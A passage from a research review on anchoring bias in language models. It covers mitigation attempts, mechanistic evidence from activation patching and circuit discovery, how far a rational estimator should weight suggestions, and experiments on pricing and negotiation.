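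Owusu and Feldman suggest that models are more sensitive to numbers that extend the range of answers upward. The choice of anchors could also contribute to the asymmetry. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor of 79 is off by one year and the low anchor of 64 by fourteen. A model that already favours 78 may shift easily to 79, and total variation distance counts a one-year shift as much as a larger one. A fair test of the asymmetry needs anchors at equal distances from the truth. Jhang used anchors at equal ratios from the truth, but the log index cannot show whether the high or low anchor had the stronger pull.

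### Warnings, background facts and second attempts

If weak preferences make a model easy to anchor, a prompt that makes it reason more carefully or gives it more information might help. Huang and colleagues tested such prompts and other countermeasures on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using their SynAnchors questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that still counted as anchored.

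| Countermeasure | Llama: comparative | Llama: irrelevant number | Llama: overall | Qwen: comparative | Qwen: irrelevant number | Qwen: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Caution to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Background knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Second attempt | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
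| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| Contrastive decoding, low layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Contrastive decoding, high layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Two-phase reasoning | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

Anchoring rose slightly in both models when the prompt included a caution to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously. The system prompt still included instructions to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, so the models had little room to act on the caution.

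Adding background knowledge made Llama's anchoring much worse, especially after irrelevant numbers, where the anchored share rose from 29.0% to 62.2%. For a question about how many billion pieces of plastic packaging UK homes throw away each year, the added fact was that the country has about 27.8 million households. A person could multiply by that number to reach an estimate, but for a model that must answer at once, it may act as a second anchor. The measure could also explain part of the increase, since relative error counts a change in any direction, including an improvement.

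When the user asked Qwen to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one, the share of comparative questions that showed anchoring rose from 43.3% to 55.0%. The first answer, already pulled toward the anchor, is still in the context when the model writes the second.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own unanchored conversations using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. This left the comparative results unchanged but slightly reduced anchoring by irrelevant numbers, which for Qwen fell from 14 of 40 questions to 11. The scoring understates any benefit because they kept the original results for the questions used in training and tested the fine-tuned model only on the rest.

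DoLa, a contrastive decoding method, chooses each token by comparing the prediction from an earlier layer of the network with the final one and favouring tokens whose probability rises between the two. Huang and colleagues hoped this would weaken anchoring, which they believe acts in the early layers. The average anchoring index on comparative questions fell for both Llama and Qwen, with Qwen's dropping from 0.463 to as low as 0.393. But the overall share of anchored questions rose for Llama and barely changed for Qwen.

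The two-phase prompt, which Huang and colleagues call Anti-DP, gave the largest improvement. It tells the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and to consider how it would judge the question without one. The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning, then gives a final answer. The overall share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7% on Llama but rose from 40.0% to 40.8% on Qwen.

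Those totals combine opposite changes. The percentages imply that anchored comparative questions fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58 on Llama and from 26 of 60 to 20 of 58 on Qwen, while anchored irrelevant-number questions rose from 11 of 38 to 13 of 39 on Llama and from 14 to 20 of 40 on Qwen. The prompt's wording may explain the difference. "Reference value" fits a question about whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, but not a stray remark about a slot machine. Telling a model to think about reference values could also draw attention to a number it might otherwise have ignored.

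None of these changes is firmly established. A rough comparison of the two proportions gives p ≈ 0.13 for Llama's overall improvement and p ≈ 0.02 for its improvement on comparative questions. With seven countermeasures tested on two models, one result at that level would not be surprising by chance. A proper test would compare answers to the same questions before and after each countermeasure was applied.

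### Instructions to reason, restate or estimate several times

Lou and Sun had little success reducing anchoring with prompts. They asked models to reason step by step, to work out the relevant principles first, to ignore the hint, and to reflect on their answer, but none of these was enough to remove the hint's effect. An instruction to ignore a number leaves the number in the context, and the model has to process it to follow the instruction.

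*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the cleanest comparison, because the same model ran with thinking switched off and with limits of up to 8,192 thinking tokens, though it used only about 620 on average at the highest limit. Its overall susceptibility to six biases did not fall as it reasoned more, and no individual bias, including anchoring, changed reliably. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whatever the limit, so its results provide little evidence about long reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning models were among the least anchored, but they were also among the largest, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning was the cause.

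The same study found that anchoring fell slightly with an added line instructing the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average anchoring score was 0.163 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the instruction lowered it by 0.015, or about 9%. Anchoring fell on all five questions and in five of the seven models, but with so few questions the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

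Asking a model for several estimates gives mixed results. Jhang had models give five estimates with a weight for each, then took the weighted average. With random anchors, Qwen3-8B's average log index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Both models' single-answer results were too uncertain to conclude much from either change. Jhang's planned formal test of whether the format changes anchoring found no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The five estimates are not independent, because they come from one reply and the later ones depend on the earlier ones and on the same anchor.

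A small pilot by Jhang changed the answer scale instead. GPT-4o-mini worked out percentages for mixed groups after seeing irrelevant numbers, and gave five weighted estimates each time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the high and low anchors produced answers 3.27 percentage points apart. On a scale from 0 to 13, the gap was 0.87 points after conversion back to percentages. An unfamiliar scale might make the anchor harder to reuse as an answer. The pilot used only four problems per condition, but the idea is easy to test further.

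Warnings can also make answers less accurate. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on several families of bias. For the judgment family, which includes anchoring, sunk costs and two other biases, prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4%. The study also tested activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it runs, here to weaken a pattern associated with the bias. Steering reduced biased responses by 26% to 32% across the families, but Qwen lost up to 19 points on tests of general ability when steered against the judgment biases. These figures do not isolate anchoring, and only people who can run the model themselves can use steering.

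### Showing both a high and a low anchor

One of Lou and Sun's countermeasures did work, which was to include both the low hint and the high one in the prompt. The models' estimates were then close to those they gave with no hint. Lou and Sun recommend collecting hints from many angles, so that no single one dominates.

Two opposite pulls can cancel while both continue to act. In a simple model of the process, each anchor draws the estimate some fraction of the way toward itself:

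$$\text{estimate} = u + w_H (H - u) + w_L (L - u)$$

Here $u$ is the estimate without anchors, $H$ and $L$ are the high and low anchors, and $w_H$ and $w_L$ are the strengths of their pulls. If the strengths are equal, the pulls cancel only when $u$ is halfway between the anchors. With $u = 100$ and both strengths at 0.3, anchors of 50 and 150 leave the estimate at 100, while anchors of 50 and 250 raise it to 130.

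High anchors shifted probabilities more than low ones in Owusu and Feldman's experiment, so it isn't safe to assume that both have equal strength. If the high anchor has a strength of 0.4 and the low one 0.2, the balanced pair of 50 and 150 gives 110.

Some anchors may be impossible to balance with an opposite one. Suppose a model would estimate that Norway has 1,000 fjords, and the prompt mentions 2,500. If models respond to differences, the matching low anchor is 1,500 below the estimate, or −500, which can't be a number of fjords. If they respond to ratios, the matching low anchor is 400, because 2,500 is 2.5 times 1,000 and 1,000 is 2.5 times 400. A user would need to know which of these is closer to how the model behaves.

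The user also needs to know the model's unanchored estimate $u$, at least roughly, and someone who knows $u$ has no need to balance anything. If the model's unanchored estimate of the number of fjords in Norway is 1,000, a user who believes there are about 2,500 might offer 2,000 and 3,000 as a fair range, and both numbers would pull the model's estimate up. Even perfect balance only restores the original estimate, which may be wrong.

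The method makes more sense when the numbers are evidence about the answer. For example, last week's lowest and highest share prices probably bracket next week's price, and a user can supply both without knowing the answer. If the anchor is a stray number, deleting it or asking the question in a new conversation is simpler than trying to cancel its effect. Neither is possible when the task depends on the number, as a negotiation does on the asking price.

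## How does a number in the prompt affect the answer inside the network?

Prompting experiments can show that a sentence about a slot machine shifts a model's answer, but not how. To learn how, researchers have to read and change the values that the network computes between the prompt and the answer, which they can do with open models such as Llama and Qwen.

### Attention, feed-forward layers and patching

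A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list at every position.

Attention is therefore the only route by which a 79 in the slot machine sentence can reach the position where the model produces its answer. It works through many small units called heads, each of which gives every earlier position a weight:

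$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $t$ is the current position, $i$ is a position at or before it, and $q_t$ and $k_i$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the head computes from those two positions. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to average information from all positions up to $t$. An exponential is never zero, so even an irrelevant number gets some weight, though training can make that weight tiny.

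Researchers use activation patching to find out which of a model's internal values (activations) matter. They run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying intact activations into a damaged run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while copying damaged activations into an intact run tests whether the intact ones were necessary for it.

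### Tracing the anchor through Llama

Huang and colleagues used the first of these tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They randomly chose six comparative and four irrelevant-number questions from those on which the model had shown anchoring. In the clean run, the model processed the whole conversation, including the anchor. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that initially represent tokens) of selected tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then repeated the corrupted run many times, each time restoring the clean activation of one token at one layer.

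Their score is the amount by which a restoration brings the output back toward the clean run:

$$\Delta D_{KL} = D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}})$$

The three $P$s are the model's probabilities for the first token of its numerical answer. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. A high score means that the restored activation carries information that the model used for its answer.

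On the comparative questions, restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" in the user's question had a clear effect in the attention parts, but not a much larger one than restoring the subject of the question. In the feed-forward parts, the anchor tokens mattered less than the subject. Irrelevant numbers had a weaker effect than the subject in both parts. In every case the anchor tokens mattered mainly before the middle layers, so Huang and colleagues call the anchoring effect "shallow".

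The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. After attention moves information from the anchor's position to later positions, restoring the anchor's position has little effect, even if later layers are still using the number elsewhere. The last position, where the model produces the answer, matters most at that stage, but Huang and colleagues did not report it separately. Their result shows that the anchor's information leaves its original position early, but the network may process it for many more layers.

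The score also does not measure anchoring directly, because it rises whenever a restoration brings back the clean answer, whether or not the anchor had distorted that answer. Comparing a high anchor with a low one would have tested anchoring more specifically. Noise is also a problem because it gives the network an input unlike ordinary text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares adding noise with swapping the chosen tokens for others that also make a normal prompt.

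In the comparative procedure, restoring the model's own reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect on the estimate that followed. If the model were mainly committing to its reply and keeping its estimate consistent with it, the reply should have mattered more.

But the test may have missed such an effect, because "Higher" limits the estimate only in combination with the number it refers to. When Huang and colleagues restored the reply alone, the anchor of 2,500 was still noisy, so the model had no clear number to combine with "Higher". A better test would leave the anchor intact and change only the reply, for example by prefilling "Higher" in half the conversations and "Lower" in the other half, then comparing the estimates. For now, the multiple-choice test by Owusu and colleagues, in which models anchored without writing a reply first, is better evidence.

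### Pathways for low and high anchors

Owusu and colleagues designed that test to study the network's internals, using 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset. They compared each prompt containing a slot machine number with a control that replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. The control keeps the slot machine sentence, so any difference comes from the number itself. They also rotated the options, which gave 400 pairs of prompts for low anchors and 400 for high anchors.

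Their measure of the anchor's pull is the difference between two logits:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor option})$$

The odds of the correct option against the anchor option are $e^m$, so a fall in $m$ means that the anchor has become more likely relative to the correct answer. With high anchors, $m$ fell by an average of 0.31 in the base Llama model, which divides those odds by about 1.4, and by an average of 7.10 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which divides them by about 1,200.

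The measure $m$ does not fully capture anchoring. After instruction tuning, high anchors lowered $m$ in Llama by an average of 1.41, compared with 0.31 before, but moved the average estimate by 2.3% of the range of options instead of 4.2%. For high anchors, the correlation between the two measures was 0.75 in the base model but only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned model.

The researchers then looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for the change in $m$. They treated the network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Testing millions of edges one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each edge's importance:

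$$\text{score}(e) \approx (a_e^{\text{anchor}} - a_e^{\text{control}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_e}$$

The first factor is how much the anchor changes the activation $a_e$ on the edge, and the second is how strongly a small change in $a_e$ would affect $m$. An edge scores highly only if both factors are large. The best version of the method averages the second factor over several steps between the control and anchored prompts, because a slope measured at one point can be misleading.

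To check a circuit, the researchers kept its activations from the control prompt and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. They call the result faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchored}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 with the control, 2 with the anchor and 3.5 when only the circuit keeps its control values, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference. A result above 100% means that $m$ overshoots its value with the control.

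| Model | Change in $m$, low / high anchor | Recovery score, low / high | Faithfulness of top 5% of edges, low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.971 / 0.965 | 0.917 / 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.962 / 0.966 | 0.890 / 1.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.936 / 0.971 | 0.678 / 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.915 / 0.953 | 0.408 / 0.864 |

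The recovery scores, all above 0.9, each measure the area under a curve that plots faithfulness against the share of edges kept, from none to all. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a small circuit always recovers 90% of the anchor's effect. Circuits that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% would still score about 0.925. With 5% of the edges, actual recovery ranged from 41% to slightly more than all of the effect. Random sets of that size recovered essentially nothing, so the method finds edges that matter.

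Ranking whole components instead of edges gave recovery scores of only 0.36 to 0.71. One component can send its output to many others, and a ranking of edges can include only the connections that carry the anchor's effect. The circuits also involve the feed-forward blocks more than chance would predict. In the base Qwen model, connections between attention and feed-forward blocks are under 5% of all edges but about 30% of the top-ranked 5%.

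Within each model, low and high anchors largely act through the same pathways. Between 66% and 71% of the top edges for one are also top edges for the other, compared with 5% expected by chance. Circuits found with low anchors also recovered most of the effect of high anchors, and vice versa, although some of the smallest circuits transferred poorly. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, for example, the top 5% of edges for low anchors recovered only 46% of the high anchors' effect.

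This sharing suggests that the network uses the same mechanism to lower and raise estimates. But some of the shared edges may simply handle multiple-choice questions, for instance by connecting a number to the letter beside it. Replacing the slot machine sentence with a useful hint would show whether the same edges also carry relevant numbers.

Base and instruction-tuned models share 64% to 66% of their top edges, but the edges they don't share can matter a lot. For low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top edges recovered 92% of the anchoring effect, while edges chosen using its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Transfer was usually better for high anchors. A change to the network that reduces anchoring in a base model might therefore stop working after further training.

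The pathways lie at different depths in the two model families. In Llama, the highest-scoring edges start mostly in the earlier layers, and their share drops sharply after the middle. In Qwen, they are spread over the middle and later layers. The Llama results agree with Huang and colleagues' tracing of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two Llama models tested here. The Qwen results show that early processing of anchors is not a general property of language models.

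### How stable are these circuits?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the same family of edge-scoring methods on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Small changes to the experiment, such as resampling the data, rewording the prompts or changing the settings, often produced very different circuits.

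This makes the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models harder to interpret. An overlap of 65% could reflect real changes from training, but circuits found in the same model using two different samples of questions might also differ by a third. Repeating the search on random halves of the 100 questions would provide a baseline.

Wording can have an even larger effect on the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with those for the other. Owusu and colleagues used a slot machine sentence throughout, so the circuits may be different for a spinner, a price or an expert's guess.

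### Which part of the prompt changes the probabilities?

Another approach is to divide credit for an answer among the parts of the prompt, without examining the network's components. *Anchors in the Machine* splits each prompt into four fields: the scene with the spinner, the comparison, the final question and the anchor number. Valencia-Clavijo then removed the fields in every possible combination and measured how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of each answer. The average change is called a Banzhaf value:

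$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{S} \left[ \log P(i \mid S \text{ and anchor}) - \log P(i \mid S) \right]$$

Here $i$ is one of the 101 candidate answers, and $S$ runs over the eight combinations of the other three fields. Valencia-Clavijo averaged $\beta_i$ over all the answers, then subtracted the average for the low anchor from the average for the high one.

The attribution result often does not match the change in the model's estimate. The two had the same sign in only 40 of the 60 comparisons. GPT-Neo-125M's estimate rose with the high anchor in all ten of its comparisons, but the attribution was negative in eight of them. In one comparison, Gemma-2B's estimate rose by 35.7 points while the attribution barely changed.

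The averaging explains much of this mismatch. If the high anchor raises the log-probability of every answer by 1, the average attribution also rises by 1, but the estimate stays the same because the answers keep their relative probabilities. If the high anchor instead makes the larger half of the answers more likely and the smaller half less likely by the same amount, the estimate rises but the average attribution does not change. An average weighted by the size of each answer would match the estimate better.

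The eight combinations also give equal weight to prompts that nobody would use. Four of the eight leave out the final question, and some contain little more than the anchor number. The attribution therefore partly measures how the number affects fragments of text.

### Copying from the context

Anchoring could be partly a side effect of copying. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. When Llama-3.1-8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of", the earlier sentence "Japan is in Asia" makes "Asia" more likely. Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more likely after appearing once. The probabilities of such tokens usually start between 0.00001 and 0.001 and can rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

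The researchers then searched for attention heads that cause this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the model's 1,024. Without the distracting context, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among the possible next tokens, and with the context it rose to about 38th. When the researchers set the output of the 36 heads to zero, the city fell to about 1,290th, and the model could still answer other kinds of questions.

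Niu and colleagues concluded that the model mostly uses different heads for different kinds of facts, but a follow-up suggests that many of the heads are more general. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested 19 kinds of relation in the same model. Switching off 80 heads chosen from a mixture of relations worked about as well as switching off 80 chosen for the relation being tested. If some copying heads work across many subjects, they might also act on numbers.

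Larger models seem to copy less. Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* and found that whole sentences also become more likely after appearing in the prompt, but that the effect is weaker in larger models. Huang and colleagues saw a similar trend for anchoring, although their larger models also differed from the small ones in other ways.

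An anchor can shift a model's average estimate even if the model only copies it in some runs and ignores it in the rest. Suppose a model would normally say that Norway has 1,000 fjords, but repeats an anchor of 2,500 in 30% of runs. The average rises to 1,450, although no run gives that answer. If the anchor instead changes how the model estimates the quantity, many answers should fall between 1,000 and 2,500. Publishing the full distribution of answers would let researchers tell the two apart.

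Simple copying alone cannot explain the multiple-choice results, because the slot machine sentence contains a number and the model answers with a letter. The network must also connect the number to the matching option. The copying studies also did not test numerical estimates. Repeating the slot machine questions with the copying heads switched off would show how much those heads contribute to anchoring.

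### Models with and without attention

If attention carries the anchor to the answer, a network without attention might respond differently. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared a family of models with attention (Pythia) to one without it (Mamba), though they used false statements instead of anchors. Mamba models are state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token instead of going back to earlier tokens. Both families learned from the same text and divide text into tokens in the same way.

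The researchers used 111 facts, about half of them national capitals. For each fact, they put a false version, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among unrelated true statements. The text had 9 or 31 lines, and the false statement came first, in the middle or last, giving 666 tests per model. The largest Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, repeated the false statement in 650 tests, compared with 566 for the Mamba model of the same size.

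A model might ignore a planted statement because it fails to process the statement or because it has learned the true answer better. The researchers checked the first explanation by planting true statements about facts the model had got wrong without any text. They checked the second by comparing the models only on facts both had got right without the text. The table gives the results of both checks for the 31-line texts.

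| Pythia / Mamba size | Falsehoods repeated, of 666 | Falsehoods repeated when both knew the fact | Unknown facts Mamba read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 / 427 | 80 / 28 of 87 | 43 of 57 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 / 542 | 73 / 40 of 78 | 14 of 14 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 / 186 | 235 / 63 of 243 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 / 566 | 264 / 210 of 279 | 7 of 8 |

A fifth, smaller pair often failed to read the planted statements at all, so the researchers did not interpret its results.

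Pythia repeated more falsehoods than Mamba in all four pairs, even on facts that both models knew, so differences in knowledge do not explain the gap. The reading check is less conclusive. Mamba-370M missed a quarter of the true statements, and at 1.4B, where the gap was largest, the check covered only six facts. The check also shows only that Mamba can usually find a statement when it has no remembered answer. As Sadi and colleagues acknowledge, it may read the statement less reliably when a remembered answer competes with it.

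The 1.4B Mamba model repeated 186 falsehoods and the 2.8B model repeated 566, a much larger difference than the one between Pythia and Mamba at 2.8B. The two families also differ in training settings and in parts of their design other than attention, so the results cannot be attributed to attention alone. The results are, however, consistent with other research, cited in the study, showing that state-space models are worse at copying from their context.

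A planted fact and an anchor both come before the question and can change the model's answer. But a planted fact directly answers the question, while the slot machine's number has nothing to do with Gandhi's age. A model can also repeat a planted fact such as "Sydney" word for word, whereas an estimate often moves only part of the way toward an anchor.

The instructions differ even more. The prompt included an instruction to answer using only the text, two worked examples of doing so, and a question that began "According to the text". Following the instructions therefore meant answering "Sydney", so Mamba's lower score could reflect a failure to follow them rather than better resistance to misleading text. Giving the same Pythia and Mamba models the slot machine questions would remove this ambiguity, because those prompts contain no instruction to use the number.

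## When is it a mistake to follow a suggestion in the prompt?

Moving toward a number in the prompt is a mistake only if the model gives that number more weight than it deserves. Any shift toward a random number, such as a slot machine result, is an error, but a colleague's guess usually carries some information, and a model that ignored it would often give worse answers. To measure how biased a model's response to a suggestion is, researchers therefore need to estimate how far a rational estimator would have moved.

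### How far should an estimate move?

Suppose a model's own estimate is 100 and its errors have a standard deviation of 20. Someone suggests 160, and suggestions from this source have errors with a standard deviation of 40. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each one by the inverse of its variance (the squared standard deviation):

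$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_s^2}{1/\sigma_o^2 + 1/\sigma_s^2} = \frac{1/40^2}{1/20^2 + 1/40^2} = 0.2$$

Here $w$ is the weight on the suggestion, and $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the model's own estimate and the suggestion. The new estimate should be 100 + 0.2 × (160 − 100) = 112.

A number from a slot machine is like a suggestion with an infinite standard deviation, so it should get a weight of zero and the estimate should stay at 100. A model that answers 130 has given the number a weight of 0.5. That exceeds the rational weight by 0.3 if the number was a suggestion and by 0.5 if it came from a slot machine, and this excess is the bias.

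The anchoring index equals the weight a model gives a suggestion, provided it gives high and low suggestions the same weight. In Jhang's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an index of 0.49 for numbers from a "reliable reference source". That weight would be about right if the model's own estimates were as uncertain as the source, and too low if the source was much less uncertain. The same index for random numbers would be pure bias.

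The calculation changes if the errors are not independent, for instance because the model and the person making the suggestion relied on the same evidence. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_o^2 - \rho\,\sigma_o \sigma_s}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_o \sigma_s}$$

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the best weight from 0.2 to exactly zero.

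A suggestion's distance from the model's own estimate also matters when the source might be worthless. Suppose the suggestion is equally likely to be a real estimate, with a standard deviation of 40, or a random number between 0 and 1,000. A suggestion of 160 is probably real (about 78%), and the model should raise its estimate to about 109. A suggestion of 300 is so far away that it is almost certainly random, so the model should hardly change its estimate.

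### Suggested prices for a T-shirt

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, 2026), a manuscript submitted to *Management Science*, tests how Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini respond to suggestions of varying plausibility. It uses more than 350,000 price recommendations from the two models, which played a pricing strategist launching a premium cotton T-shirt that costs $12 to make and competes with shirts at $40 to $95. Over 1,000 runs without a suggestion, Claude's average price was $63.71 and GPT's was $56.97.

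In the other runs, one extra sentence gave a suggested price and its source, such as an intern, the user's manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. Each combination of source and price had 300 runs. The table shows the average shift across all seven sources. The implied weight is each shift divided by the distance between the suggested price and the model's usual average.

| Suggested price, Claude / GPT | Claude: shift | Claude: weight | GPT: shift | GPT: weight |
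|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | 0.02 | −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | 0.13 | −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 0.46 | −$4.51 | 0.45 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 0.45 | +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 0.15 | +$17.76 | 0.54 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | 0.05 | +$12.74 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | <0.01 | +$5.55 | <0.01 |

Both models gave much less weight to absurd prices than to plausible ones, as a rational estimator should when a source might be worthless. But even a small weight on a huge number can distort an estimate. The suggestion of $1,000 raised GPT's price by almost 10%, and its effect was larger when it came from an intern (+$7.89) than from McKinsey (+$2.81).

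Some of the change in GPT's prices seems to have come from the extra sentence itself, which pushed them up whatever number it contained. A suggestion of $58, close to GPT's usual average, raised its price by $3.55 on average and by $6.07 when the suggestion came from an intern, which took the average past $58. The weight of 0.88 for $70 is therefore probably too high, and the 0.45 for $47 too low.

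An anchoring index calculated from these two moderate suggestions removes any upward push that they share. It is 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT, and varies with the source:

| Source of the suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| An intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| An external consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
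| The user's manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that the source had little influence on GPT at the moderately high price, where every source raised its recommendation by $10.67 to $12.31. The difference was bigger at the low price, where GPT's recommendation fell by $7.60 when the source was McKinsey and by only $0.66 when it was the intern. Across both prices, GPT followed McKinsey more than the intern.

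These weights are hard to judge because nobody knows the right price for the T-shirt. McKinsey might have market data that the prompt lacks, which could justify a weight of 0.63. GPT also gave an intern's unexplained number more weight than its own analysis, which is harder to defend.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef also made the product description vaguer or removed some of the financial details. The index rose slightly, from 0.45 to about 0.5 for Claude and from 0.69 to between 0.75 and 0.78 for GPT. They stress that having less information did not make the models more resistant to suggestions. That is reasonable, because an estimator with weaker evidence of its own has more reason to rely on others.

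The results may not apply to other models. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash, but left it out of the main analysis because its answers were unstable and showed little or no sensitivity to the suggestions. All these figures are for suggestions made before the model answered. A challenge after it answered shifted Claude's answers much more, but the advice then also contradicted its own earlier choice.

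### Opening offers in negotiations

In a negotiation, the suggestion comes from someone who gains if the other side follows it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from a dataset of online listings. Each pair negotiated twice per item, giving 322 negotiations per condition. Both sides had a target price. In one condition, the seller's prompt contained a description of the anchoring effect and an instruction to open above the seller's target. In another, the buyer's prompt also contained a warning about this tactic and suggested ways to resist it, such as making a low counteroffer.

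The researchers scored the final price $p$ by the buyer's utility:

$$u_b(p) = \frac{p_{\text{max}} - p}{p_{\text{max}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

A buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price, 0 if it pays $p_{\text{max}}$, and below 0 if it pays more than that. The researchers set $p_{\text{max}}$ 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The models did not see $p_{\text{max}}$.

| Model on both sides | No instruction | High opening offer | High opening offer, buyer warned |
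|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

All four models did worse as buyers when the seller opened high, and warning them that the offer was inflated recovered only part of the loss. An opening offer can reveal what a seller will accept, so an unwarned buyer has some reason to expect a higher price. A warned buyer has much less reason to do so, which makes the remaining loss better evidence of bias than the loss without a warning.

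Without a warning, reasoning helped only one of the two buyer models that used it. Against the same seller model, high opening offers lowered the utility of QwQ, a reasoning model, by 0.26, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, lost 0.40, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.38. With a warning, o1's loss fell to 0.20 and QwQ's to zero, while GPT-4o still lost 0.32 and Qwen2.5 lost 0.20.

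A higher final price does not prove that the buyer anchored, because the instruction also changed the seller. In one published pair of negotiations over an apartment, a GPT-4o seller opened at either $2,550 or $2,750. The GPT-4o buyer's first two offers were $1,530 and about $1,900 in both negotiations, so the opening price did not visibly change what it proposed. But the seller who opened higher also conceded less. The buyer accepted the seller's third price each time, paying $2,150 after the lower opening and $2,450 after the higher one. Testing the buyer against a scripted seller that made the same later offers after either opening would show how much of the effect comes from the buyer.

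### Wrong diagnoses

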